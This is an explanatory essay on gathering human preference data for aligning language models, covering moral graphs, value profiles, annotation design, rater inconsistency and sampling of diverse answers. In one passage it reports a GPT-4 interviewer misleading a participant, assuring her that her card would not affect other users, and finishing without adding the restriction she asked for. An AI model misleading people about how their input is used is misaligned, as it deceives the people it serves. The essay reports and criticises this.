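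In the trial, each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. An interviewer built on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People often begin with a slogan or a rule, so the interviewer could ask what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what somebody they admire would notice in the same situation. A second prompt turned the replies into a card with a title, a one-line instruction and a short list of things to attend to, and the participant could ask for changes. The process produced a card for 97% of participants.

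Before showing a participant a new card, the system looked for an existing card with the same meaning and, if it found one, showed that instead. The final graph has 85 distinct cards. About 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well, which is reassuring because some of them were approving text drafted from another person's interview.

### Which value is wiser?

The cards alone don't show which value should guide an answer, so Klingefjord and colleagues also ask whether somebody who moved from one value to another became wiser. They reject a simple vote because people live in different circumstances and because values improve with experience, so many people may later outgrow the most popular value. By "wiser" they mean that a person who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that context. The new value either clarifies what the old one was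 about or balances it with something else that matters. A language model writes the contexts, which are short phrases such as "When advising someone in distress".

Participants compare cards by reading stories. GPT-4 takes two cards that might be related, identifies what both are about, and writes a story in which a fictional person moves from one to the other. In one parenting story, the narrator wants to instil discipline, realises that her real aim was a sense of achievement, and decides that curiosity leads there more reliably. Each participant reads three stories and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the context. Some pairs get no arrow. For example, participants saw neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment as the better of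 the two.

The method picks winners with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. A page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it, and a card ranks highly if participants judged it wiser than other highly ranked cards. In a simple form, with the customary constant of 0.85, the score of card *v* is

$$s(v) = 1 + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{s(u)}{n(u)}$$

where the sum covers every card *u* with an arrow to *v*, and *n(u)* is the number of arrows that leave *u*.

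Suppose a trial on the care-home question produced four cards: "Keep the family close", "Protect the carer", "Share the load" and "A say in her own life". Participants judge the third wiser than each of the first two, and the fourth wiser than the third. The first two cards score 1 each, the third 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7, and the fourth 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 ≈ 3.3. "Share the load" has the most arrows, but "A say in her own life" ranks first under PageRank with only one. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to recruiting for an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals.

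The result depends on the assumption that wisdom is transitive. Perhaps nobody compared "A say in her own life" directly with "Protect the carer", and someone who did might have preferred "Protect the carer". Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

### What 500 Americans made of it

The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to match the United States population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 100 arrows and one small loop of circular judgements, which the researchers left out when they picked winners. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, and Lowe worked at OpenAI for most of the project.

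In a survey straight afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt that the moral graph process represented them well, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two exercises, each with 300 Americans, in which people submitted principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's. The moral graph process scored higher than both on every relevant question.

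Klingefjord and colleagues also mixed cards from all three scenarios and asked participants which were wise to apply. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. The researchers read this as a sign that the values generalise to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are too general to tell a question about abortion from one about weapons, which would count against the researchers' claim that cards give fine-grained guidance.

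The method may also be able to find experienced people's views without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. In 60 interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more judgements came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. However, this is one value in one scenario, and it came from 22% of those interviews, or about 13 people. The rest produced 19 other values.

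### Doubts about the interviewer and the question

The interviewer is itself a language model, and Klingefjord and colleagues print a transcript that shows why this matters. The participant began by calling abortion murder and saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want. Asked about her own life, she recalled a pregnancy scare at college, when she would have had an abortion. The model then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which instructs ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs. She objected that this would have ChatGPT encourage Muslims and Buddhists in religions she believes are false. The interviewer assured her that the card would not guide conversations with other users. This was misleading at best, since the exercise was meant to find values for a shared model and her card did go into the graph. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but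 the interviewer thanked her and finished without adding that restriction.

Her original view was that abortion breaks a commandment, while the card treats all faiths alike. A human interviewer could have made the same mistake, but here a single model conducted every interview, drafted the cards, decided which ones matched and wrote the stories. Any tendency it has to soften people's views will therefore affect the whole graph.

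The question about wisdom may also favour some moralities over others, because it rewards values that clarify or balance. Somebody who thinks "Thou shalt not kill" is absolute will not regard balancing it as progress. In this participant's part of the graph, the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. Some Christians would recognise their religion in that, but those who think scripture settles the matter regardless of conscience would see it as their opponents' position. Klingefjord and colleagues count the change as a gain because the winning card is less ideological. They also argue that many conflicts of value are illusory, since a slogan is not a value, and say they had to leave only about 4% unresolved. But their definition of a value already excludes rules, which makes that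 percentage less meaningful.

Klingefjord and colleagues' best reply is that participants from across the political spectrum made these judgements themselves. But participants judged stories that GPT-4 had written to make each change look like growth, and the researchers concede they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple check would be to show half the participants the reverse story, in which a parent who relied on curiosity discovers the worth of discipline. If most people approved of whichever story they saw, the arrow would reflect the storytelling.

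It is also unclear how long the approval lasts. Participants answered the survey right after fifteen minutes with an attentive interviewer who thanked them for nearly everything they said, and the study reports no later check. A researcher could contact them a month later to see whether they can pick out their own card from several. The study's most striking figure, 89%, is also described inconsistently. In the main text it is the share of participants who thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph, but in an appendix it is the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. Participants could think their value's position was fair without endorsing the winning value over it.

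The three researchers later wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* with nearly thirty co-authors, including Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan. They argue that free text is also flawed, because a written principle such as "be honest" doesn't specify what a value is or how it relates to other values. They want a format that limits what can count as a value, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence without deciding what anyone says. The lists of things to attend to are one such format. The comparison with grammar doesn't answer the objection about commandments, though, because a grammar with no imperative mood would stop some people from saying what they mean. A table in the paper describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

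### Learning from explanations

Raters could instead add a sentence of explanation to each judgement, which takes far less time than an interview. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) sort judgements by these explanations. They convert each explanation into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then use K-means, a standard procedure, to cluster explanations with similar numbers. A psychologist chose the largest number of clusters that still seemed distinct. Judgements about duties formed three clusters, concerned with care and compassion, with protection and the law, and with dignity and autonomy. The clusters contain judgements and not people, so Ruth could reason from compassion on one question and from autonomy on the next.

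A model then learns to predict each judgement from the text and the cluster. Training penalises the model when its predictions for a cluster do not match the actual mix of judgements there. The penalty is meant to make the model's probabilities reliable for every cluster, not only on average.

Parappan and Henao measure accuracy by the chance that the model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where guessing gives 0.5. On duties, their model reached 0.78, against 0.69 for one trained only on majority judgements. Two rival models that were also given the cluster reached 0.75 and 0.76, so most of the improvement came from the cluster information. Random clusters gave 0.62, which suggests that the content of the explanations mattered. The gain was smaller on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, from 61% to 64% of pairs predicted correctly. For those comparisons,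 the model used value labels that other researchers had assigned to the pairs instead of raters' explanations.

For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took 31,000 situations that people had written and had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties relevant to each. GPT-4 also judged whether each one supported or opposed the action. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. Once the researchers took the clusters into account, 85% of the disagreement over duties disappeared, as did 97% of the disagreement over rights. These figures are not evidence that people disagree because they reason from different values, since the "disagreement" is between considerations that one model listed. All three human reviewers approved 91% of the entries they checked, so the lists are sensible, but they do not record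 why any rater chose anything.

Each situation in this dataset has only 2.3 duties on average, so random clustering would also remove much of the disagreement. If a procedure randomly assigns each of two opposing duties to one of three equally large clusters, they will land in different clusters two times in three, leaving no disagreement within clusters. The 85% should therefore be compared with about 67%, not zero. The clusters of explanations may still be useful for human raters, but the paper tests them only on GPT-4's lists. The method also needs an explanation for every new prediction, so a developer would have to ask each user for one or supply a cluster in some other way.

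### Describing a rater in a paragraph

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) infers raters' values from their ratings alone, rather than asking raters to state them. One language model takes some of a person's past ratings and writes a value profile, a short text about the values that might explain them. A second model uses the profile to predict how the person will rate new items. The researchers compare this with giving the second model the past ratings themselves, or demographic facts such as age and religion.

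They measure how much each description lowers the average prediction loss, the same kind of penalty that training a reward model minimises. Suppose the loss is 0.90 without any information about the rater, 0.80 with her past ratings and 0.82 with her profile. The ratings lower the loss by 0.10 and the profile by 0.08, so the profile preserves 80% of the usable information in the ratings. On the four larger datasets, the best profiles preserved more than 70%.

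Profiles capture 70% of the information that past ratings give about raters, which is not the same as explaining 70% of the variation between raters. In the invented example, past ratings removed only a ninth of the loss. The evidence about people comes from three of the four datasets, which cover American political opinions, hate speech and toxic chatbot conversations. The fourth is the GPT-4 collection, where each value, right or duty stands in for a rater.

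Demographic facts did worse than profiles. In most of the datasets they improved predictions only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The exception was the opinion survey, where political affiliation predicted political answers well and demographics were more useful than profiles. Predictions were generally best when the model had both. For the toxic conversations, sorting raters into just two groups by profile preserved 60% of the usable information. When the researchers sorted them into four groups, the groups cut across all the demographic categories, so a developer who balanced raters by demographics alone could miss the main way they differ.

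That difference seems to be how easily people take offence. In the two-group version, one group's profile mentions a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other's mentions sensitivity to potential harm. These profiles predict ratings well, but they describe how strict a rater is and give little idea of why. Her strictness might come from her values, her tastes or a temporary mood.

The profile can only reflect what the ratings contain. Ruth and Martin made the same choices in every version of the care-home question until the mother asked to move, so before that point a model would have had no basis for telling them apart. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values may fit the same ratings and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. They suggest letting people edit their profiles or create them in interviews. They leave for later whether people feel the profiles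 represent them.

### A card for Ruth

Ruth's interview might go as follows. She begins by saying that children should look after their parents. Asked for a time when this mattered to her, she remembers that her grandmother learned she was moving into a home from the man who came to measure the wardrobe. The card might read:

> **A say in her own life**
>
> Help the user include her mother in decisions about her mother's care.
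>
> - WISHES the mother has expressed about where and how she wants to live
> - DECISIONS she can still make herself, even if others have to carry them out
> - MOMENTS when the family discusses her as if she were not there
> - FREEDOMS that a move would take from her, and any that it would give back

A pairwise choice would have recorded only that Ruth preferred the duty answer to the own-life answer, as it did for Martin. Her card contains no objection to care homes, which suggests that she will change her choice when the mother asks to join her friend in one. The card also suggests that she would favour an answer she wasn't shown, in which the model asks what the mother wants. Comparisons would reveal the same value only if the developer thought to vary the mother's wishes. *Full-Stack Alignment* makes this point about integrity. To find out through comparisons whether someone values integrity,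 a researcher must choose the right trade-offs to ask about, and so must already have some idea of what integrity involves.

Martin's interview may be less productive. He dislikes institutions, and the chatbot interviewing him would try to find out what value explains that dislike. It might be privacy, but he may simply dislike institutions, in which case a polite and persistent chatbot could talk him into a value he doesn't have.

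Even with Ruth's card, a person or a model still has to score each answer. Klingefjord and colleagues propose that a system identify the context of a conversation and retrieve the highest-ranked card for it, and that annotators or a language model then rate how well each answer follows that card. They had not yet trained a model this way when they published. Annotators may disagree about the duty answer, which explains how the family could keep the mother at home. One may give it a high mark because he assumes that she wants to stay, while another gives it a low mark because it never suggests asking her. If she has dementia, they must also decide whether "wishes" means what she said five years ago or what she said this morning. Ruth could explain what she meant, but she will not be there for the many thousands of answers that must be scored to train a reward model. The developer therefore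 has to pay for ratings as well as interviews, or rely on an AI judge whose reading of the card Ruth has never approved.

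## How the rating task shapes the answer

When a developer pays for ratings, each rater sees an instruction, a user's message, two or more answers, and buttons or a box for a response. The developer chooses all of these, and different choices could produce different data from the same raters.

### Whose standard the rater applies

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a standard someone else wrote, so disagreement means a rater made a mistake or the standard is unclear. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and their disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to know.

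To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition.

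| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 74% sounds respectable until one discounts agreement by chance, which Fleiss' kappa does as follows:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Working backwards from the descriptive group's figures, chance alone would have produced about 67%, so these raters covered only a fifth of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

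The control group's results should concern developers most. Its members were asked a question that referred to criteria, but they agreed no more than people who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Without detailed guidance, raters seem to fall back on their own views. A developer who writes only "choose the more harmless answer" will probably get descriptive data, and may then treat the disagreement in it as error. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets in the field have this problem, and neither survey opinion properly nor apply one standard consistently.

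High agreement among raters shows that they could follow the guidelines, but it doesn't show that the guidelines are right, because twenty people could apply a bad definition of hate speech as consistently as a good one.

For a contested value, descriptive annotation suits a developer who doesn't yet have a policy and wants to know how opinion divides. It is expensive to do well. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of raters for each item, and cite a study that collected labels from 641 people on just 15 examples. The developer can't easily tell a sincere minority view from an accidental click. Reducing the labels to a single majority verdict wastes most of the money spent collecting them.

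Prescriptive annotation suits a developer who has chosen a policy, such as leaving the care-home decision to the user. Outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them, which they can't do with raters' unwritten standards. But somebody has to choose the policy, and no guidelines cover every case. If they forbid telling the daughter what she owes her mother, each rater must still decide whether "many families find a way to keep a parent at home" breaks the rule, and will probably rely on her own judgment.

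### Better for whom?

Descriptive questions also differ from one another. Ruth can answer "Which answer is better for you?" by imagining that she is the daughter. To answer "Which is better for most users?", she has to predict what would suit strangers. To answer "Which is better for society?", she has to consider people outside the conversation, including the mother, and the effect of giving a million families the same advice. Ruth might pick the duty answer for herself and the balancing answer for most users, since she knows that many people disagree with her. If she worries that women already do most of the unpaid care, she might pick the own-life answer for society.

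The question about most users has a factual answer that a survey could check, so a rater can get it wrong. It can also remove minority preferences from the data. Suppose that of 100 raters, 60 personally favour the balancing answer and 40 the duty answer, and all of them know roughly how opinion divides. If they answer for themselves, they split 60/40, and the best-fitting gap between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry model is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. If they answer for most users, all 100 choose the balancing answer. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so the reward model learns as large a gap as its training allows.

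Raters can also read vague words such as "helpful" differently, and asking the same rater again won't reveal it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency. A researcher would have to interview raters about the word or test statistically whether groups use it differently. If people hold different values, there may be a case for giving them different models, but if they only read the question differently, the developer should fix the question.

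Judging by the control group in the hate speech experiment, changing a few words in the instructions may not fix this problem. A developer who wants raters to predict what most users would prefer should probably explain this at length, with examples of a rater choosing an answer she dislikes because she expects most users to prefer it.

### What each format records

A forced choice between two answers is quick, and raters don't have to agree on what a 7 out of 10 means. But it doesn't record how strongly a rater feels, whether she finds either answer acceptable, or whether she has a view at all.

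A tie button recovers some of this, but the developer must then decide how to use ties in training. Suppose 35 of 100 raters choose the duty answer, 15 choose the own-life answer and 50 choose the tie. If the developer discards the ties, the duty answer wins 70% of the remaining ratings and the best-fitting gap is 0.85. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for each answer, the same ratings give a 60/40 split and a gap of 0.41. Raters also choose the tie for different reasons. Some think the answers are equally good, some cannot compare them, and some want to finish quickly.

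Votes from a "both bad" button don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the gap between two scores. To use these votes, the developer needs a second model of whether an answer is acceptable in itself. A "don't know" button may matter even more for contested values. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research on opinion surveys in which the distribution of answers shifted dramatically once people could say they had no opinion.

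A numerical scale lets a rater record that both answers are bad, for example by scoring them 15 and 20. But one rater's 60 may express the same approval as another's 85, so average scores partly reflect how generous the raters are. Psychologists have also known since 1971 that people may prefer A to B in a direct choice and still rate B higher on a scale. A developer who converts scores into wins and losses may therefore get different winners from one who asks raters to choose.

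Written reasons take the longest, and of these formats, only they would let Ruth mention the mother's wishes. They are useful only if the reason a rater writes is connected to her choice.

### Reasons for the wrong answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method that psychologists first used with photographs of faces. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer, labeled as the one the participant had chosen as better, and asked why they had chosen it. On four of the 20 trials, it showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

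One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this other answer for "specific and accurate information".

The reasons participants wrote suggest that 91% is too high an estimate of the share of raters who have no idea what they prefer. In 42 of the 200 swaps, the reason drew on the answer the participant had rejected. In 69, it fitted the original choice, as if the participant had written it from memory without reading the page. In another 71, it was too vague to match to either answer ("Good response. I like it"). Nine participants noticed the swaps but did not object to any at the time, and described them only in a questionnaire afterwards.

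The set-up made swaps easy to miss. The page showed a single unlabelled answer with no way to look back, whereas professional rating tools often keep both answers in view. Participants also agreed with the dataset's original labels on only 56% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the two answers in many pairs probably seemed about equally good to them. Language models did most of the coding of participants' reasons, with manual checks. For contested values, the earlier experiments on moral attitudes that Wu cites may be a better guide. People in those experiments noticed only between a third and a half of the reversals of their own moral views, though that is well above 9%.

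Wu's experiment gives developers little reason to discard pairwise choices, since ordinary rating tools don't swap them. But it is a reason to distrust short explanations written after the choice, especially generic ones. Keeping both answers on the screen while the rater explains her choice would be a simple precaution.

### The same rater on another day

A more direct check on a rater is to give her the same item twice. Few datasets allow this, but Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored in PRISM, a 2024 collection of conversations in which 1,500 people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the pairs (20%).

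In 44 of those cases the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classify 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, in which the rater had no preference and gave a number because the task required one. They classify another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed fair the first time and evasive the second. A rater could also see the balancing answer in the care-home case as either fair or evasive.

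The researchers selected these 44 cases for their large differences, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves on identical items. Context may also explain some of them, because PRISM showed several models' answers together at the start of a conversation. A plain greeting could deserve a low score beside a warmer one and a high score beside gibberish.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, which is closer to a contested judgement. Three pairs of requests mean the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the same request in more technical language.

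Dropping inconsistent raters shifts the results toward judging requests more harmful. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't random noise. The scale may explain part of the pattern, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer who filters for consistency may also remove lenient people whose views are sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They propose repeating a small share of items, which would at least show which questions people answer inconsistently.

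Position on the screen also affects choices. Wu recalls a study from the 1970s in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason. Developers usually randomise the order of answers so that position doesn't favour either one overall, but the position effect still makes the gap between them look smaller. If the true difference in score between two answers is 0.85 and being on the left adds 1 to an answer's score, the better answer wins 86% of the time on the left and 46% on the right. The average is 66%, which implies a difference of only 0.68.

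Randomising the order won't deal with tiredness or distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain could change what raters reward. Some workers may move between labelling disturbing material and comparing chatbot answers, and might carry the strain of the first job into the second. If each person's bad days come at random and push in no particular direction, a large dataset will average them out. That stops working if many raters share the same conditions. Say that rested raters choose an answer full of warm reassurance 40% of the time, strained raters choose it 70% of the time, and a third of all judgements come from strained raters. The expected share is

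$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.4) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.7) = 0.5$$

and a million more judgements under the same conditions will not bring it back to 0.4.

This proposal makes five predictions and includes a plan for an audit, but it contains no measurements of raters. It acknowledges that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less on preference ranking. The idea is plausible, and developers could test it more easily than anyone else because they can record how long a rater has been working and what she saw beforehand. Public datasets seldom include this information.

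Unstable labels can weaken a reward model without much changing its accuracy. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained two small reward models on the result. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by less than one percentage point. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank steadily, and halved once 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. If labels split 70/30 between two answers, reversing a tenth of them at random makes the split about 66/34, so the same answer still wins, but by less. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more damage and nearly destroyed the signal. Contested questions are likely to produce many pairs with small gaps.

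### How many people per item

If the population is split 70/30, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will favor the less popular answer about 16% of the time. All five will agree about 17% of the time, making the care-home question look undisputed.

More raters per item would help, but would leave less money for other items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, examines this trade-off for evaluations of which of two models better matches human judgements. The budget is *N* × *K*, where *N* is the number of items and *K* is the number of responses per item.

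The researchers built a simulator and fitted it to real datasets on subjects such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. Model A draws its responses from the same distribution as the human raters, while model B's distribution has noise mixed in, so a good evaluation should show that A is better. They varied the total number of responses from 100 to 50,000, and the number per item from one to 500, to see when the difference between the models became statistically significant.

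The best value of *K* depended mostly on how they measured success. One measure was whether a model's most common response matched the most common human response. Another, total variation, compares the whole distributions by adding up the differences between them:

$$TV = \sum_m \left| P_{\text{model}}(m) - P_{\text{human}}(m) \right|$$

where *m* runs over the possible responses. If people split 70/30 over the care-home answers, a model that splits 70/30 and one that splits 55/45 both get the majority right. Total variation gives the first model 0 and the second 0.30.

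When the researchers scored models by the majority response, extra raters per item mostly made the comparison less reliable, because with many responses both models give the majority answer and the worse model scores as well as the better one. On a set of 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, it took at least 1,000 responses, with one per item, to separate the models by majority. When the models were scored by total variation, 500 responses were enough, with 80 per item.

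In *Building better AI benchmarks*, their summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. This is good advice for developers working on contested values, who should care about the range of opinion. An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that for a fixed budget, collecting up to 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer.

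Copying these numbers would be a mistake, though. A budget of 500 responses, at 80 per item, covers about six conversations. Six may be enough in a simulation where every item comes from the same distribution, but no six real conversations could cover care homes, abortion, immigration and everything else people ask about. Eighty also gave the clearest result at that budget, so fewer responses per item might be enough. Pandita and colleagues say they could not afford to check their simulations against newly collected data. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounts for how individual raters behave and finds that significant results need larger budgets, though collecting more responses per item remains an efficient way to use them.

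The study is about testing models, and training has different requirements. A reward model has to learn about many kinds of prompts, but with a fixed number of ratings, a developer who assigns ten raters to each prompt can cover only a tenth as many prompts as one who assigns a single rater. A reasonable compromise is to assign many raters to a small set of contested prompts and one rater to each of the rest.

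### Answers that raters never see

All of this assumes that the answers raters see differ in ways that matter. Developers usually get candidate responses by asking one model the same question several times, or by asking several models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) shows how this can fail. In its example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular answers, raters' choices among them can't reveal that difference.

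Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, first surveyed what people want. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four short answers. One was the default answer from Meta's model Llama 3.3. The same model wrote the other three to express different values, and the researchers selected and labelled them by hand. For most prompts, these three were a balanced answer and one from each end of a value dimension. The analysis used the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values.

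People's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but in every country a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values. These dimensions explained little of the difference between countries. Most of the variation was within countries, so a separate model for each country would not have dealt with it.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, all of them leaned almost exclusively towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and their answers matched 41% of human preferences. They leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

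The 41% is only a rough measure of how many people chatbots serve. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score of any model on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. They also scored people and models differently. A person who liked the middle could pick the balanced answer and score 0.5. For models, a judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and decided which was more secular, for example, so a slight lean counted the same as a strong one. This probably makes the models look more extreme than they are. The judge was also wrong on 9% to 20% of the answers the researchers had labelled themselves. These problems do not account for the finding that 21 models leaned the same way.

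When a model wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets of four included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help. Asking many more times would also be inefficient. If each answer has the same independent chance *q* of being traditional, then 1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ = 0.15, so *q* is about 4%, and it would take about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional answer.

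Zhang and colleagues got a wider range of values from four responses by having the model write them together, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither. The models could evidently write such answers but seldom did so by default.

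To find out whether this matters for training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and compared three sources of candidate answers: one model sampled repeatedly, the 21 models that PRISM had used, and one model with the new instruction. The GPT-4o judge acted as the rater and always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. The researchers then tried to teach two Llama models that value by four methods. One method put examples in the prompt, and the other three, including Direct Preference Optimization, changed the model itself. All four methods largely failed when the candidates came from repeated sampling or from the 21 models. With the deliberately varied candidates that the new instruction produced, the three methods that changed the model led to answers that beat the original model's on the chosen value about 70% to 90% of the time.

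No people made choices in this part of the study, and the judge that labelled the training data also graded the results. The experiment therefore shows that a consistent preference for tradition can be learned from one kind of candidate set and barely shows up in the other. It doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the resulting model, and they might not if it presents a caricature of tradition. The candidate answers carry the same risk. A rater who agrees with the duty answer may still reject it if the model has written it as a sermon, and the data will then count her as favouring something else.

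The researchers used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The comparisons came from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, who were hired through a data-labelling company and were separate from the 15,000 survey participants. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Annotators gave written reasons for 44% of the comparisons, which may help to identify responses that moralize.

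The dataset is a clear improvement for studying contested values, but the evidence behind its design covers only two broad dimensions and mostly everyday requests. The survey's participants were judging answers to other people's questions and might have chosen differently for their own. Even with the new instruction, four in ten sets of answers contained no traditional one, and the answers a model generates to reflect "diverse values" may leave out the value a rater cares about. Zhang and colleagues ran a small pilot, with about 200 people per country, that let participants who disliked every answer describe the one they wanted.

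## Crowd workers, population samples and users

The results of even a carefully designed rating task depend on who does the rating. Crowd workers rate answers for pay, usually through an online marketplace or a data-labelling company. A population sample is a group chosen to match a country on characteristics such as age and sex, though researchers often recruit it from the same marketplaces. Users are unpaid and rate answers to their own questions while they use a product.

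### Hiring a crowd

On a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, a researcher posts a task and a rate of pay, and registered workers who qualify can take it. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) used a short survey on Mechanical Turk to select a racially and politically mixed group of 641 people in the United States, whom they paid above the minimum wage. The group was still 85% White, and 59% were liberal while 29% were conservative.

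For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 Prolific workers £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. That comes to about £15,750, before Prolific's fees. Large companies often use contractors instead. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google, report that their raters were contractors whose wage complied with living-wage laws. They don't give the hourly rate, citing privacy.

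Developers publish little about the people who rate their commercial models, so the clearest recent figures come from research datasets. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used 550 raters and breaks down their 23,000 judgements by group. Raters in the United States supplied about 55% of the judgements, raters in England 39%, and everyone else 7%. People aged 35 or over supplied 84%, whereas the typical rater in the 2023 review by Kirk and colleagues was between 25 and 34, so it is risky to generalise about crowd workers from any one project.

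Language and location are harder to change. Outside the United States and Britain, Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues set up 33 national studies to offset this, but their sample still skewed White, Western and educated. All participants spoke English, and nine in ten were at least somewhat familiar with language models.

Often nobody can check who the raters were. *Web(er) of Hate*, a 2025 survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half of them (78) report no demographics. Age and gender are among the details most often reported, but only three datasets mention political leanings, which predict some ratings better than age or gender does.

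### Screening for quality, and for agreement

Some paid raters click at random, so every project needs a way to remove them. The easiest method is to compare each rater's answers with those of the researchers or the other raters, but this is also the most dangerous method when the questions are about contested values.

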